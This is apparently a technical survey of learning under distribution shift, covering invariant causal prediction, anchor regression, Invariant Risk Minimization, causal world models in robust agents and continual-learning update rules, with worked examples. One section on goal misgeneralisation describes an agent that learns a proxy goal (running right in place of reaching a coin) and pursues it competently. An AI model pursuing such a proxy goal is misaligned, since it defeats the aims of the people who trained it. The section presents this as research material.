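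Rojas-Carulla and colleagues prove that the best predictor based on an invariant set of inputs S has the smallest worst-case error over all domains in which P(Y | X_S) stays the same. The other inputs cannot lower this worst-case error, because in some of these domains they are noise unrelated to Y and to S, and a predictor that uses them can do no better there than one based on S alone.

*Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression* (2019) distinguishes the *Markov blanket* of Y, which contains every input that adds something to the prediction, from the *stable blanket*, which contains the inputs that remain useful when the prediction must also be stable. In the blood test example, X₂ belongs only to the Markov blanket. When there are several stable sets, *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) ranks them by their worst-case error. It proves that the worst case occurs when the variables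 with changing mechanisms become deterministic functions of their causes, so there is no need to consider every possible random mechanism.

These guarantees depend on knowing which mechanisms will change. A blood test that was stable in five hospitals may use a different reagent in the sixth. In *A Unifying Causal Framework for Analyzing Dataset Shift-stable Learning Algorithms*, Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019) arrange stable distributions in a hierarchy. They conclude that the right amount of stability depends on how concerned one is about large shifts, because more stability lowers average accuracy.

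### Anchor regression

*Anchor regression* makes the amount of protection adjustable. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, start from an *anchor*, a variable A that records where variation in the training data comes from, such as the hospital or the year, and that nothing else in the system influences. They split the prediction error Y − bX into a part that A predicts linearly and a remainder, and choose b to minimise

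E[(remainder)²] + γ·E[(part predicted by A)²].

With γ = 1 this is ordinary least squares. A larger γ penalises errors that differ systematically between hospitals or years.

Their main example has a hidden confounder H:

X = A + H + noise and Y = X + 2H + noise.

A is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and H and both noises have variance 1. The causal effect of X on Y is 1, but least squares gives 5/3 because a high X suggests a high H. For any slope b,

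Y − bX = (1 − b)·A + (3 − b)·H + (1 − b)·(noise in X) + (noise in Y).

The anchor predicts only the first term, so the quantity to minimise is

(3 − b)² + (1 − b)² + 1 + γ(1 − b)².

If a fixed shift t replaces A in a new domain, the expected squared error is the same expression with t² in place of γ. Choosing γ = 5 therefore minimises the worst expected squared error over all shifts of size up to √5, about 2.24 times the size of those in training.

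| Method | Slope | Error at t = 0 | Error at t = 1.8 | Error at t = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares (γ = 1) | 1.67 | 3.22 | 4.66 | 10.33 |
| Anchor regression (γ = 5) | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.28 | 5.33 |
| Causal effect (γ → ∞) | 1.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The causal slope beats least squares only for shifts larger than 2, and it beats anchor regression with γ = 5 only for shifts larger than about 3.46.

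Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove the same equality between penalty and worst case for linear models with any number of variables, including models in which the anchor acts directly on Y or on the hidden variables. When the anchor acts in these ways, anchor regression no longer recovers the causal effect, even as γ grows without limit, but its guarantee for prediction still holds. In a second example, they shift the hidden confounder instead of X. Predicting with the true causal effect is then less accurate than least squares and anchor regression for shifts of every size, because the causal predictor is designed to withstand changes in X.

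The guarantee covers only shifts that add something to a variable, and only in directions in which the anchor already moved the training data. In the scanner example, the change in *a* multiplies a variable, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. The user also has to choose γ. If all variables are jointly Gaussian and there is a single anchor, γ = 3.84 minimises the 95th percentile of the mean squared error across anchor values, so the user can choose γ by deciding how rare a case to prepare for.

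*Causality-oriented robustness* (2023) extends anchor regression to more general interventions on the noise. At its most cautious setting, the extended method is guaranteed to recover the causal coefficients only if the training domains disturb the inputs in enough different directions and don't change Y's own noise. Researchers have since tried anchor regression on intensive-care data.

### Robust agents must have learned a causal model

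These results show that causal knowledge is enough for a certain kind of robustness. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a converse, that an agent that does well under enough different shifts must have learned a causal model, however it was trained.

The agent makes a decision, possibly after some observations, and receives a utility that depends on the decision and the state of the world. Its *regret* is how far its expected utility falls short of the best possible. The shifts are *local interventions* and random mixtures of them. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that doesn't depend on the other variables, such as setting it to a fixed value, adding a constant or reversing its sign. The agent is told which shift has occurred but gets no new training.

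This task differs from that of the causal predictor, which has to work without knowing the shift. In the scanner example, an agent that understood the causal structure and learned that the images were now negatives would reverse the weight on X₂ and keep the error at 0.2.

The proof reconstructs the causal model from the agent's decisions alone. Imagine a doctor who decides whether to treat. Treatment is worth +1 if the patient has a disease and −1 if not, and doing nothing is worth 0. An observer wants to know p, the probability of disease when everyone has been exposed to some substance. The doctor learns that a patient comes from an all-exposed population with probability q, and otherwise from a population in which nobody has the disease. The expected value of treatment is

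qp − q(1 − p) − (1 − q) = 2pq − 1,

so an optimal doctor treats whenever q is above 1/(2p). If the observer varies q and sees the decision switch at 0.625, then p must be 0.8. If the switch comes at 0.833 when nobody has been exposed, the probability of disease without exposure is 0.6. Exposure therefore causes disease in some patients, and the observer has found this out without seeing a single patient. *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, explains how the argument continues: it works backwards from the utility to its direct causes, then to their causes, until it has covered everything upstream.

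An observer learns less from an imperfect agent. A doctor with a regret of up to 0.05 might switch anywhere between q = 0.594 and q = 0.656, so the observer could only place p between about 0.76 and 0.84. Richens and Everitt prove that, for small regret, this uncertainty grows in proportion to the regret. It can prevent the observer from detecting weak causal links.

The theorem rests on strong premises. The agent must have low regret under every mixture of local interventions on all the relevant variables, including those it cannot observe, and no existing system is known to meet this condition. The observer must know the utility function. The agent's decision must not influence the parts of the world that determine the utility, which fits diagnosis but excludes most robotics. The theorem also holds only for almost all environments, because in some finely balanced ones a variable can change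 without affecting any optimal decision. An agent that is robust to fewer shifts needs less causal knowledge, but the theorem does not determine how much less. The theorem shows only that the information is present in the agent's decisions, not how a network stores it.

The theorem is perhaps most useful as a limit on what training can achieve. From data in one domain, an algorithm can learn P(X, Y) but, without further assumptions, not whether X causes Y or Y causes X. An agent that handles all known shifts in both variables has to have learned that direction, so no algorithm can produce such an agent from those data alone.

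Later work has relaxed several premises. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the theorem to agents whose actions change their environment, such as a robot in a factory. *General agents contain world models* (2025) varies the goals instead of the environment. It shows that an agent competent at a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned to predict the results of its actions, but an agent that optimises only the immediate result need not have learned this. Such predictions do not always reveal which variables in the environment cause which others.

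*What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) replaces low worst-case regret with low average regret and allows randomised decisions. The agent must still approximate the effects of its own actions, but the result does not extend to counterfactuals, such as whether a patient who died would have lived with another treatment. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) examines what an agent must keep in memory when it infers its situation from its own history.

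### Causal models and the wrong goal

Some alignment researchers hope that causal representations would also reduce goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a proxy that coincides with the intended goal during training. For example, an agent trained on a game in which a coin always lies at the right-hand end of the level may learn either to reach the coin or to run to the right, and it scores the same either way. A system that represented the coin and the position as separate causes of human approval could detect that its data do not distinguish them. It could remain uncertain and request a demonstration in a level where the coin lies elsewhere. Once the coin had moved, a few examples might be enough to correct the system, because the rest of its model would still hold.

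Proponents acknowledge that finding causal structure is hard even when the variables are known, and that learning the variables from raw data is harder and may take too much computation. No method can distinguish two features that always occur together until the data include cases where one occurs without the other. They therefore propose to model only human preferences causally and leave the rest to ordinary deep learning. Even then, a system that has learned what people want may not pursue it, and the research might advance AI capabilities more than safety.

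Richens and Everitt's theorem makes the gap between knowledge and goals precise. They take the utility function as given, and they also prove that an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions for any utility that depends on the modelled variables, so the same model would serve an agent with the wrong goal equally well. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) builds on their definition of an agent and calls one "robustly capable" if its decisions are optimal under every shift. A robustly capable agent that had learned the goal of running to the right would do so competently in every new level, wherever the coin was.

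## Learning what is invariant from several domains

Building a causal predictor requires knowing which inputs cause the target, but researchers usually don't have the causal graph. They may instead have data from several domains, such as different hospitals. If the relation between an input and the target differs between two hospitals, a predictor should not rely on it at a third. A relation that is the same at both may reflect a causal mechanism, or the match may be a coincidence.

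### Testing every subset of the inputs

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this reasoning into a procedure called Invariant Causal Prediction (ICP). For linear models it works as follows:

1. Choose a subset of the inputs and fit a linear regression of the target on it.
2. Test whether the same regression fits every domain, with prediction errors that have the same distribution everywhere. Keep the subset unless the test rejects it.
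3. Repeat this for every subset, including the empty one.
4. Return the inputs that all the kept subsets have in common.

If the target's mechanism is the same in every domain and no hidden variable confounds it, a test at the 5% level rejects the set of direct causes at most 5% of the time. When that set passes, the intersection of all passing sets contains only direct causes. So with probability at least 95%, everything ICP returns is a direct cause. This guarantee doesn't require knowing what changed between the domains.

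In the scanner example, exposure X₁ causes severity Y, and scan brightness is X₂ = aY + noise. Let a be 1 at hospital A and 0.5 at hospital B, and let the variance of exposure be 1 at A and 4 at B.

| Subset | Hospital A | Hospital B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Variance of Y is 2 | Variance of Y is 5 | Rejected |
| X₁ | Slope 1 | Slope 1 | Kept |
| X₂ | Slope 0.89 | Slope 1.67 | Rejected |
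| X₁ and X₂ | Weights 0.2 and 0.8 | Weights 0.5 and 1 | Rejected |

With enough data to detect these differences, ICP returns X₁, the true cause. But if exposure had the same variance at both hospitals, severity would have the same distribution at both, and the empty subset would also pass. ICP would then return nothing, because the empty subset shares no inputs with any other. ICP can also return nothing when two measurements of exposure are nearly interchangeable, because a subset containing either one without the other may pass.

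Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, note that the set ICP returns is often empty or contains only a few of the causes, for instance when the domains are not diverse enough or a hidden variable influences the target. A predictor that uses only some of the causes can also be inaccurate. In one of their examples, Y = X₁ + X₂ + noise, and the training domains differ only in X₁. Every subset that contains X₁ passes the invariance test, so ICP correctly identifies X₁ as a cause but leaves out X₂. If the mean of X₂ then rises by t in a new domain, a predictor based on X₁ has an expected squared error of 2 + t², which grows without limit as t increases.

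The number of subsets doubles with each added input and exceeds a billion for 30 inputs. Images pose a more basic problem, because the relevant causes are objects and diseases, not single pixels.

### Training a network to be invariant

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, replaced the search over subsets with the training of a neural network. The network turns an input x into a representation Φ(x), and a classifier w turns the representation into a prediction. With Rₑ for the average error in training domain e, Invariant Risk Minimisation (IRM) is the problem

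minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ), where w must also be the best classifier on Φ in each domain separately.

If Φ retains a spurious feature, no single w is best in every domain, because the best way to use that feature differs between domains. For squared error and the usual classification loss, requiring one w to be best in every domain means that the expected target given Φ(x) is the same in all of them.

Checking the condition exactly would require solving a separate optimisation problem for each domain. The practical version, IRMv1, fixes w at the number 1 and minimises

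Σₑ [Rₑ(Φ) + λ·(slope of Rₑ(w·Φ) at w = 1)²].

The slope is zero if multiplying all predictions by a factor slightly above or below 1 would not reduce the error in that domain. The number λ sets the weight of this penalty. In the scanner example, with exposure again having variance 1 at both hospitals, the best factor for the least-squares predictor 0.2·X₁ + 0.8·X₂ is 1 where a = 1 and about 1.47 where a = 0.5, so this predictor incurs a penalty. For X₁ alone, the best factor is 1 at both hospitals.

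Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, describe several alternatives. One of them is risk extrapolation (REx), which Krueger and colleagues proposed in 2020. It penalises the variance of the error across domains:

Σₑ Rₑ + β·Var(R₁, …, Rₘ).

Equal errors are easy to check, but a predictor can have them without being invariant. X₁ alone has an error of 1 at each of the same two hospitals. The predictor 0.5·X₁ + X₂ has an error of 0.5 at each, so REx ranks it above X₁ however large β is, but its error is 6.5 at a hospital where a = −1. A third training hospital with a different value of a would solve the problem here, because the error of any predictor that uses X₂ is a quadratic function of a, which can be equal at two values of a but not at three. Unlike IRM, REx also penalises a causal predictor when diagnoses are noisier at one hospital than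 at another.

### The Colored MNIST experiment

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on MNIST, a collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits. They labelled the digits 0 to 4 as 0 and 5 to 9 as 1, flipped a random quarter of the labels, and then coloured each image red or green. The colour matched the final label in 80% of images in one training domain, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test domain. Because of the flipped labels, a predictor that uses only shape can reach 75% accuracy in any domain, while one that uses only colour reaches 85% on average in training but 10% in the test domain.

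| Method | Accuracy in the training domains | Accuracy in the test domain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible use of shape alone | 75% | 75% |

The accuracies of the trained models are averages over ten runs. IRM came close to the greyscale model, although the difference between 80% and 90% was the only clue that colour was unreliable.

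The design is very unfavourable to ordinary training. Colour predicts the label better than shape does only because the experimenters flipped a quarter of the labels, and the relation between colour and label then reverses completely. Arjovsky and colleagues expect ordinary training to have a good chance of succeeding when the image almost determines the label, as when several people annotate each picture.

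A more serious problem is how they chose IRM's settings, such as λ. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, point out that these were chosen using accuracy in the test domain, while the settings for ordinary training were arbitrary. They repeated the experiment 100 times with random settings, using squared error. IRM still had clearly lower test error than ordinary training. But when the settings were chosen from the training domains alone, the resulting model did notably worse in the test domain than one that always outputs zero, which favors neither class. A hospital with no labels of its own would have to choose the settings this way.

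IRM's result on coloured MNIST also depends on the version of the task. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) tests the original IRM code on a different version, with the training data split into domains in two ways. In one split, the two colours of each label occurred in the ratio 60:40 in one domain and 40:60 in the other. IRM did no better than ordinary training with either split, although a model given greyscale images solved the task.

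### How many domains are enough

For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues proved that invariance in the training domains extends to all domains if there are roughly d − r + d/r sufficiently different training domains, where d is the number of inputs and r is the rank of the representation (the number of independent directions it keeps). The Colored MNIST experiment had two training domains, and its networks received 392 pixel values. With that many inputs, a linear representation of rank 10 would need more than 420 domains.

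Rosenfeld and colleagues found a lower, exact threshold for the number of training domains in a model where the label comes with some stable features and some unstable ones, whose averages for each class differ between domains. If all relations are linear, the best solution to the IRM problem uses only stable features exactly when there are more training domains than unstable features. Otherwise, some combination of unstable features looks stable and also lowers the error.

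A combination of unstable features can satisfy IRM's condition at the training hospitals and still fail at a new one. Suppose the brightness and contrast of a scan are both unstable. At hospital A, sick patients average 3 on brightness and 1 on contrast. At hospital B, they average 1 and 3. Healthy patients average the negatives of these values at each hospital, and the noise is the same everywhere. Neither feature has a stable relation to the disease, but their sum averages 4 for sick patients at both hospitals, so it satisfies IRM's condition. At hospital C, sick patients average 1 and −3, so the sum averages −2 and a model that relies on it would tend to classify them as healthy. If C had been among the training hospitals, no combination of the two features would have satisfied the condition. Images usually have far more unstable features than a study has hospitals.

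In the nonlinear case, even many domains may not help. Rosenfeld and colleagues surround each training domain with a large ball in the space of unstable features. They construct a predictor that uses only stable features inside the balls and all features outside them, as an ordinarily trained predictor would. With 100 unstable features and a suitable ball size, fewer than four training cases in a million fall outside, so IRM's penalty is almost zero. But a moderately different domain lies almost entirely outside the balls. If the unstable features have the opposite relation to the label there, the error rate can be about 97.5% or higher. The construction, which also works against REx, shows that a bad predictor can score very well on these objectives, but it doesn't show that training will find one.

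How many domains a learner needs depends on what one assumes about how they differ. Kamath and colleagues proved a more favourable result for problems with finitely many possible inputs and labels. If the probabilities depend on the domain's parameters through an analytic function, which is very smooth and cannot change its behaviour abruptly, almost any two domains determine which predictors are invariant across all domains. In a simplified Colored MNIST, with one bit for shape and one for colour, the domains differ in a single number, and two domains are enough. When the domains are hospitals, nobody knows a function of this kind that relates their parameters to the probabilities.

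### A predictor that passes the practical test

The favourable result applies to IRM's exact condition, but Kamath and colleagues show that the practical condition, which allows only rescaling, can select a worse predictor than ordinary training does. In their two-bit example, shape disagrees with the label 10% of the time in every domain. Colour disagrees with it 20% of the time in one training domain, 25% in the other and 90% in the test domain. Labels are +1 or −1, and the loss is half the squared error.

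| Method | Output when shape and colour both indicate +1 | Output when only shape indicates +1 | Training losses | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 and 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM, exact condition | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM, practical condition | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 and 0.17 | 0.38 |

The practical condition produces a predictor that relies on colour more than the one from ordinary training does. The yes-or-no answers of all three predictors match the shape, so the predictors are equally accurate and differ only in confidence.

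For squared error, a predictor f meets the practical condition if the average of f² equals the average of f·Y. Both averages are linear in the rate at which colour disagrees with the label, so if they are equal in two domains, they are equal in all domains. Adding domains therefore does not exclude the bad predictor. That predictor does worse than the exact solution only if colour's average disagreement rate in training is between about 29% and 71%, where colour is a weak predictor of the label.

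When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on a version of Colored MNIST with these rates, IRM and ordinary training did about equally well. IRM's disadvantage became clearer when the network processed shape and colour separately.

Limited data is also a problem, because random variation makes even a true invariance look slightly inexact. Kamath and colleagues took three domains in which IRM finds the right predictor and changed the disagreement rates by at most half a percentage point. After that, only the predictor that always outputs zero met the practical condition exactly. So λ can't be too large for the amount of data, and they know of no principled way to choose it.

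### Which relation should stay the same

Later methods address some of these problems. One variant by Ahuja and colleagues requires the invariance condition to hold only approximately, and has a bound on the number of samples it needs. Others try to infer what kind of invariance to require, because IRM assumes that the target's relation to the representation is the same in every domain, which is wrong under label shift, for example.

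Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, consider three possibilities:

| What stays the same across domains | Causal structure |
|---|---|
| The distribution of Φ(X) given Y | The target causes the inputs |
| The distribution of Y given Φ(X) | Inputs cause the target, and a hidden variable influences the inputs |
| The distribution of Φ(X) | A hidden variable influences both the target and some of its effects |

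Making the wrong feature of the data invariant can remove information the model needs for prediction. Pneumonia was more common at Mount Sinai than at the NIH. A representation with the same distribution at both sites could not reflect that difference, so it would have to discard much of the information about the disease.

Their method measures how far the current representation violates each requirement, using a statistic that is zero only when two variables are independent. It gives the most weight to the requirement with the smallest violation while also training for accuracy. Training for accuracy is essential because a representation that ignores its input satisfies the requirements in the first and third rows perfectly. Behnam and Wang prove that the method identifies the right structure as data accumulate. It did so on synthetic data, and it outperformed methods with a fixed requirement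 on Colored MNIST. The proof assumes that one of the three structures is correct and that the domains are diverse enough to distinguish them.

Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) ask in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* why domain generalization methods have not consistently beaten ordinary training on standard benchmarks. A predictor that works in every domain must be optimal in the training domains, and its representation must keep all the information about the stable causes. Invariance penalties are meant to enforce a further property, which nobody can verify with few domains, and they can violate these two requirements in the process. The researchers argue that combining several models helps to keep the necessary information, which would explain why such ensembles have done better.

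### Using a few labelled cases from the new domain

If several predictors look invariant in training, labelled cases from the target domain can help choose between them. Kostin and colleagues asked how many such cases are needed. Their learner has plenty of source data, n labelled target cases and a list of candidate subsets of the inputs. It trains a linear predictor on the source data for each subset. The list can express partial causal knowledge, for example that two inputs are causes and that a symptom may or may not have shifted.

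Their main example extends the one with two causes. Let Y = X₁ + X₂ + noise, and add two symptoms, X₃ and X₄, each equal to Y plus noise. All noises have variance 1. In the target domain, X₁, X₂ and X₃ each receive an additional shift of t, but the mechanism of X₄ is unchanged. The expected squared errors there are:

- 1 for the two causes alone
- 1/2 for the causes and X₄
- 1/3 + t²/9 for all four inputs

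The predictor that uses every variable is best when t is below about 1.22, and the one that excludes X₃ is best above that. Someone who knows the whole causal graph and which mechanisms shift, but not how much they shift, therefore still cannot tell which predictor to use.

The *margin* is the difference in target error between a candidate and the best candidate. Kostin and colleagues prove that, if the best candidate is good, the learner can match it once the margins exceed roughly

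log(number of candidates)/n.

At t = 4, the margin between the last two predictors is about 1.6, and very few cases should be enough to distinguish them. At t = 1.2, the margin is about 0.007, and distinguishing them takes on the order of 150 cases, ignoring constants, but the choice hardly matters when the margin is so small. Causal knowledge is thus most useful after a large shift, because the unstable candidates then have conspicuously large errors. The theorem also requires a minimum number of target cases, however large the margins are, and this minimum grows slightly faster than linearly with the number of inputs.

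A predictor built with source data can also be worse than one built without them, which researchers call *negative transfer*. The procedure guards against this by splitting the target cases in half.

1. On the first half, fit an ordinary regression that ignores the source data. Discard every candidate whose predictions differ from this regression's by more than its own likely error, which is about d/n for d inputs. If no candidate remains, return the regression.
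2. On the second half, combine the remaining candidates into a weighted average that favours those with low error. Discard candidates whose predictions are too far from the average, where the tolerance is about log(number remaining)/n. Repeat until no more candidates drop out, and return the average. If a round would discard all of them, return the one closest to the average.

The guarantee is the smaller of two bounds. One is the usual bound for learning from the target cases alone. The other is the sum of the best candidate's error, the largest margin the procedure cannot detect, and a term for the limited source data.

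Averaging matters because picking the candidate with the lowest error on the target cases has a much weaker guarantee, with an extra error of about √(log(number of candidates)/n). With 50 labelled cases and four candidates, and leaving out constants, the extra error is 0.17, compared with 0.03 for averaging. Learning nine weights from the target alone gives 9/50 = 0.18. If the candidates are all 512 subsets of nine inputs, averaging gives 0.12, not much better than learning from the target alone. A long list of candidates is therefore useful mainly if the first step eliminates most of them.

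Kostin and colleagues prove a lower bound showing that no algorithm can avoid the dependence on margins. They consider two candidates with margin Δ and unlimited source data. If the number of labelled cases, n, is smaller than a constant divided by Δ, then for every algorithm there are problems on which its excess error is at least Δ/8 with a probability that does not shrink to zero. An algorithm that must pick one of the two candidates can end up with the full error of the worse one. Each labelled case provides only about Δ worth of evidence, so the learner needs about 1/Δ of them. The bound covers only two candidates, and whether the logarithm is necessary for longer lists remains open.

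Simulations of the four-input example agree with this. With four labelled cases and a medium-sized shift, the procedure did worse than the best stable predictor, and longer lists generally widened the gap. With eight cases, the gap was much smaller.

The tests on real data used a *light tunnel*, a laboratory device with known causal relations between its lamp, polarising filters and sensors. One test was to predict one sensor's reading from other measurements, using 10,000 samples from each of three source domains. The list of candidates came from ICP's tests, and an intervention on another part of the device created the target domain. The model trained on all source data had the largest error there, followed by anchor regression and the predictor based on ICP's intersection. The two-step procedure had low error with few labelled cases, and with more of them it also beat picking the candidate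 with the lowest error. The subsets that ICP kept were therefore more useful than the intersection it returned.

A second test used camera images from the tunnel to predict the lamp's brightness. The candidates were 21 linear models on top of a pretrained image network, one for each pairing of a training method (ordinary training, IRM or minimising the worst domain's error) with a subset of the three source domains. When trained on all three domains, the methods produced very similar models with high target error, which Kostin and colleagues attribute to the domains' lack of diversity and the flexibility of the image features. Picking the candidate with the lowest error led to negative transfer, which the two-step procedure avoided.

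The third dataset recorded the activity of ten genes in single cells, with one gene as the target. The domains differed in which gene the experimenters had suppressed. ICP rejected every subset, probably because many unrecorded genes influence the recorded ones, so Kostin and colleagues used all 512 subsets of the other nine genes as candidates. This test therefore evaluated the selection procedure without any causal knowledge. In all three tests, they estimated the procedure's tolerances from the data using a rule of thumb that worked best in practice but does not necessarily satisfy the theorem's conditions.

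## Proofs about when to remember and when to forget

Kostin and colleagues' selection procedure uses one batch of labelled cases from one new domain. In continual learning, labelled cases keep arriving and the domain keeps changing, so the learner must decide at every update how much to keep from older data. Older data reduce noise and save training time, but they may describe conditions that no longer exist.

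### Five update rules

The common rules differ mainly in what they preserve.

| Rule | Update | What it preserves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | Train further on new data only | Whatever the new data happen not to overwrite | Forgetting |
| Replay | Train on new data mixed with stored old examples | Accuracy on the kinds of data in the store | Memory, and training time spent on old data |
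| Weight penalties | Train on new data, but penalise changes to important weights | Weights that mattered for old tasks | Slower learning of new tasks |
| Separate parameters | Add new weights for each task and leave the old ones alone | Old tasks, exactly | A growing model that must recognise the task |
| Periodic retraining | Train a new model from scratch on recent data | Whatever the recent data contain | Full training every time |

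Plain fine-tuning repeats the step

θ ← θ − η·(gradient of the error on new data),

where θ stands for the network's weights and η for the step size. If a step changes weights on which an older task depends, accuracy on that task falls. Researchers call an abrupt loss of this kind *catastrophic forgetting*. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, observed it in a network that learned ten Atari games in turn. On a scale where 10 means at least human level in every game, its total score with plain gradient descent stayed below 1.

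Replay avoids this because each gradient is computed from both old and new data. A learner that stores all its data and samples from it evenly is in effect training jointly on all of it. But the store grows with the number of tasks, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues consider impractical when there are many.

Their alternative, *elastic weight consolidation* (EWC), is a weight penalty that needs no stored examples. After learning task A, the network learns task B by minimising

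L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2)·Fᵢ·(θᵢ − θᵢᴬ)².

Here L_B is the error on task B, θᵢᴬ is the value of weight i after task A, and λ sets how much the old task counts. Fᵢ measures how steeply the error on task A rises when weight i moves. Suppose two weights are both 0 after task A, with F₁ = 9 and F₂ = 0.25, and task B's error, ½(θ₁ − 1)² + ½(θ₂ − 1)², is lowest when both equal 1. With λ = 1, each weight settles at 1/(1 + Fᵢ), so the first weight, which matters more to task A, moves only to 0.1, while the second moves to 0.8.

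The penalty comes from Bayes' rule. For two independent sets of data,

log p(θ | A, B) = log p(B | θ) + log p(θ | A) − log p(B).

The term log p(θ | A) contains all the information that task A's data provide about the weights, so a learner with the exact term could discard the data. EWC approximates this term with a Gaussian that is centred on the old weights and treats the weights as independent. It is therefore an attempt to match the result of joint training without storing task A's data, and the approximation is most accurate near the old weights.

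Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested networks on handwritten digits, with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed way for each task. Penalising changes to all weights equally kept the network from learning the new task properly, while EWC let it learn the task with little loss on the old one. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) confirmed in a replication with the same title that EWC forgets much less than plain training, but learns new tasks slightly less efficiently. *STABLE* (2026) also keeps the network close to an anchor, which it moves to the latest solution after every task. In one run over 100 tasks, average forgetting grew more and more slowly, from 4.2% after 10 tasks to 8.6% after 50 and 9.9% after 100.

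All these results count forgetting as a loss. Under concept shift, however, the old relation between inputs and target is no longer correct, so a penalty for forgetting it preserves an error.

Periodic retraining deliberately drops old data. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Marklund and colleagues, 2023) describes a system for predicting electricity prices that trains a new network every month on the previous twelve months of data. Starting afresh avoids the gradual loss of plasticity measured in continually trained networks. But it wastes the computation used to train earlier models, and the system can't learn anything that takes more than a year of data. *Unlearning-based sliding window for continual learning under concept drift* (Woźniak and Klonowski, 2026) proposes removing the influence of outdated examples from the existing model instead.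 On streams of images, this was competitive with retraining on a sliding window and needed less computation.

### How much of the past to average

A single moving number is enough to show why a learner might want to forget. Suppose that the average severity of an infection in a region takes a random walk. Every week it moves up or down by a random amount with variance 1, and the week's data give an estimate of it with noise variance 10. A learner that averages the last W estimates has an expected squared error of

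10/W + (W − 1)(2W − 1)/(6W).

The term 10/W comes from noise, which averaging reduces. The other term comes from outdated data. The latest movement is missing from W − 1 of the W estimates, the one before it from W − 2, and so on. Together, these missing movements add a variance of ((W − 1)² + (W − 2)² + … + 1²)/W².

| Weeks in the average (W) | Error from noise | Error from outdated data | Total |
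|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| 6 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 6.2 | 6.7 |
| 50 | 0.2 | 16.2 | 16.4 |

A window of five or six weeks is best, and one of more than 30 weeks is worse than the latest estimate alone. In general, the best window is close to √(3 × noise variance / step variance). If the weekly step variance were 0.01, about 55 weeks would be best.

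A learner can do better still by fading old data out gradually. The rule

U ← U + α(Y − U)

moves the current estimate U a fraction α of the way towards each new observation Y. The best α here is about 0.27, which gives an error of 2.7, and the learner has to store only one number. If the movements and the noise are Gaussian, no rule that uses past observations alone has a lower expected squared error.

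Late labels add an error that no choice of window can remove. If outcomes become known d weeks late, the target has moved d more times, and every error in the table rises by d. With a delay of eight weeks, the longest in the systems that Kopanitsa followed, the best window's error is 11.2 instead of 3.2. Methods that adapt to unlabelled inputs during use are meant to avoid this wait.

Jeong, Johari and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts*, prove that the same trade-off applies to ordinary training when each past period has its own weight βₖ. The expected excess error is proportional to the sum of two terms. The first measures how far the next period's distribution is from the weighted mix of past ones. The second, Σ βₖ²rₖ, measures sampling noise, where rₖ is large for periods with few examples. If sampling noise dominates, pooling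 all data is optimal. If change dominates, the best weights depend on the pattern of change. For one pattern, the newest period gets extra weight and all periods share the rest equally. For another, the weights decay exponentially with age. The theorem covers only the changes that remain after removing trends and seasons, and it assumes these are many small, independent random changes, which Jeong and colleagues call a strong assumption.

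### Regret when the best model changes

In the random walk, the learner knew how fast the target moves. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2013), in *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization*, asked what a learner can guarantee if it knows only a limit on the total amount of change. In each period t, the learner picks a model X_t and pays a cost f_t(X_t), such as its prediction error. Its *regret* compares this cost with that of the best model for each period, x_t*:

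Σ (E[f_t(X_t)] − f_t(x_t*)).

Comparing a learner with the best model at each moment is a stricter test than comparing it with the best fixed model. In one of their examples, the loss is x² for the first half of the time and x² − 2x for the second, so the best choice is first 0 and then 1. The best fixed choice, ½, has a loss ¼ higher in every period. A learner that matches the best fixed model in hindsight may therefore still perform far worse than it could.

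Besbes and colleagues measure change by a *variation budget* V, which limits the sum over all periods of the largest difference between f_t and f_{t−1}. For convex costs and noisy gradients, they prove that the best worst-case regret over T periods is of order

V^(1/3)·T^(2/3).

A simple procedure reaches this rate by restarting gradient descent every Δ periods and ignoring everything before the restart. Within one block, the regret against the best fixed model is of order √Δ, which adds up to T/√Δ over all T/Δ blocks. Measuring regret against the best model in each period instead adds at most about 2ΔV in total. The two terms balance when Δ is about (T/V)^(2/3).

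Ignoring constants, when T = 1,000 and V = 1, the learner should restart every 100 periods and has an average regret of 0.1. When V = 8, it should restart every 25 periods and has an average regret of 0.2. If V grows in proportion to T, every learner's average regret stays above some positive constant in the worst case. The random walk changes steadily in this way, so its error levels off at 2.7 instead of falling to zero. If V grows more slowly than T, because changes become rarer or smaller, the average regret can approach zero.

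Gradient descent can achieve the same rate without restarting if it uses a constant step size proportional to (V/T)^(1/3), because larger steps make the influence of old data decline faster. The usual practice of shrinking the steps over time can fail because the learner eventually stops responding to change.

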